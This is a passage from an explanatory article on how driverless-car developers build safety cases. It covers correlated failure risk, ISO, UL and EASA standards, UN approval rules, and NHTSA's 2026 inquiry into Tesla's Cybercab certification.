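By the 3/n rule, testing the first claim takes about 30,000 varied encounters without a miss, and the second takes about 60 successful tests. If the two systems fail independently, the cars will fail in 1 in 200,000 encounters, or hit a stationary vehicle 0.5 times per 100 million miles, so the claim seems to hold.

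But suppose that one miss in five has a cause that also disables the emergency braking, such as thick fog. The second system then fails in

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24%

of the cases that matter, and the cars hit 2.4 vehicles in 100 million miles. The developer has met its target only if the two systems rarely fail together, so the safety case has to include evidence for that as well. The 60 tests of emergency braking must include conditions in which the main software is likely to fail.

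A safety case also sets out what would prove it wrong. If the cars fail to detect stationary vehicles more often on public roads than they did in testing, the developer has to revise the argument or restrict where the cars drive. After an update, engineers can work out which claims depend on the changed software and repeat those tests, instead of restarting the mileage count.

Developers usually write their own safety cases and have a reason to find the evidence convincing. An independent reviewer can look for missing hazards and unsupported assumptions, but needs access to the evidence. Waymo describes its method publicly and says it gets independent analysis of the process, but outsiders cannot judge the argument for a particular software release without seeing the full case.

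### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the main international standard for safety-related electronics in cars, deals with faults, but no single standard covers every way a driverless car could cause harm. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could control it. The rating determines how strict the design and testing must be. For the most serious hazards, the standard suggests that random hardware faults should cause a dangerous failure less than once in 100 million hours.

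A car can also cause a crash when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, for example when its camera cannot detect a van in fog. ISO 21448 covers such cases, as well as foreseeable misuse, such as a driver looking at a phone. Developers have to reduce the dangerous situations they know about and look for others.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies these ideas to AI in vehicles. Developers have to show, for example, that their training data cover the intended conditions, that the labels are accurate and that they tested the network on separate data. UL 4600 is a US standard for the safety case of an autonomous product as a whole, including its maintenance, remote support and behaviour after a crash. It lists many topics that the safety case must address, but mostly lets developers choose the methods.

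In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning for systems that assist people or work alongside them. It is not meant for aircraft that fly without human oversight. Traditional aviation standards require engineers to trace each line of code back to a written requirement, which they cannot do for a network's weights. EASA's guidance therefore extends the checks to the data, the training process and the trained network's performance across its operational design domain. It also covers what the system must explain to its users.

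For the car approaching the stationary van, the different documents would lead engineers to examine different problems:

| Document | Main concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A broken wire disables the brakes |
| ISO 21448 | Poor performance without a fault | Fog hides the van from a working camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Weaknesses in data and AI components | The training data contain few vans at night |
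| UL 4600 | Gaps in the overall safety argument | Nobody has considered what happens after the car hits the van |
| EASA guidance | Trustworthy machine learning in aviation | A network that detects runways works poorly in low sun |

None of these documents sets an acceptable crash rate for a driverless car. A company that follows all of them must still decide, or let a regulator decide, how much risk is acceptable.

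### Approval before and after sale

The UN rules approved in June 2026 make the safety case part of the approval process. Authorities also audit how the manufacturer manages safety, test the car on tracks and public roads, and require reports once it is in use. A new model has no crash record, so authorities must rely mainly on the safety case and their own tests.

The rules have two versions. One is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, such as Japan and those in the European Union. Countries have at least six months to object to a new regulation of this kind, so it was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. Unless enough object, it should take effect in early 2027. The other version is a model for national rules and also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It does not apply there until the US adopts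 it in its own law.

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards. Most of these standards concern equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, so a driverless car with ordinary controls needs no special federal approval. A car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption, which NHTSA can grant for up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. It granted one to Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox in July 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026).

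Tesla chose to certify its Cybercab without an exemption from federal safety standards, although the car has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026, it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of the cars. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an inquiry covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles to examine how far Tesla's certification relied on its decision that some standards did not apply.

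The agency then ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million, as Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) reports. One request concerns a standard that requires a foot control for the brakes, which the Cybercab does not have. In June, NHTSA proposed changing this standard for automated vehicles, but the existing rule still applies. The agency also wants to know whether Tesla based its certification on cars with temporary controls that it later removed.

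According to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*, Michael Brooks of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety sees no reasonable way to read the standards that would allow the Cybercab. Tesla maintains that the car complies. It had answered NHTSA by early November, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its response contains no information, so outsiders cannot assess Tesla's reasoning.

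Even if Tesla is right about every standard, that would not show that the Cybercab drives safely, because no federal standard tests how well an automated driving system handles traffic. The closest is the new rule on automatic emergency braking, and Potter reports that NHTSA has postponed its deadline by two years from September 2029. The US government is funding a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first national performance standards for automated vehicles. Until such standards exist, NHTSA can investigate and order recalls when a driverless car proves unsafe, but the driving software does not need the agency's approval before the car carries passengers.
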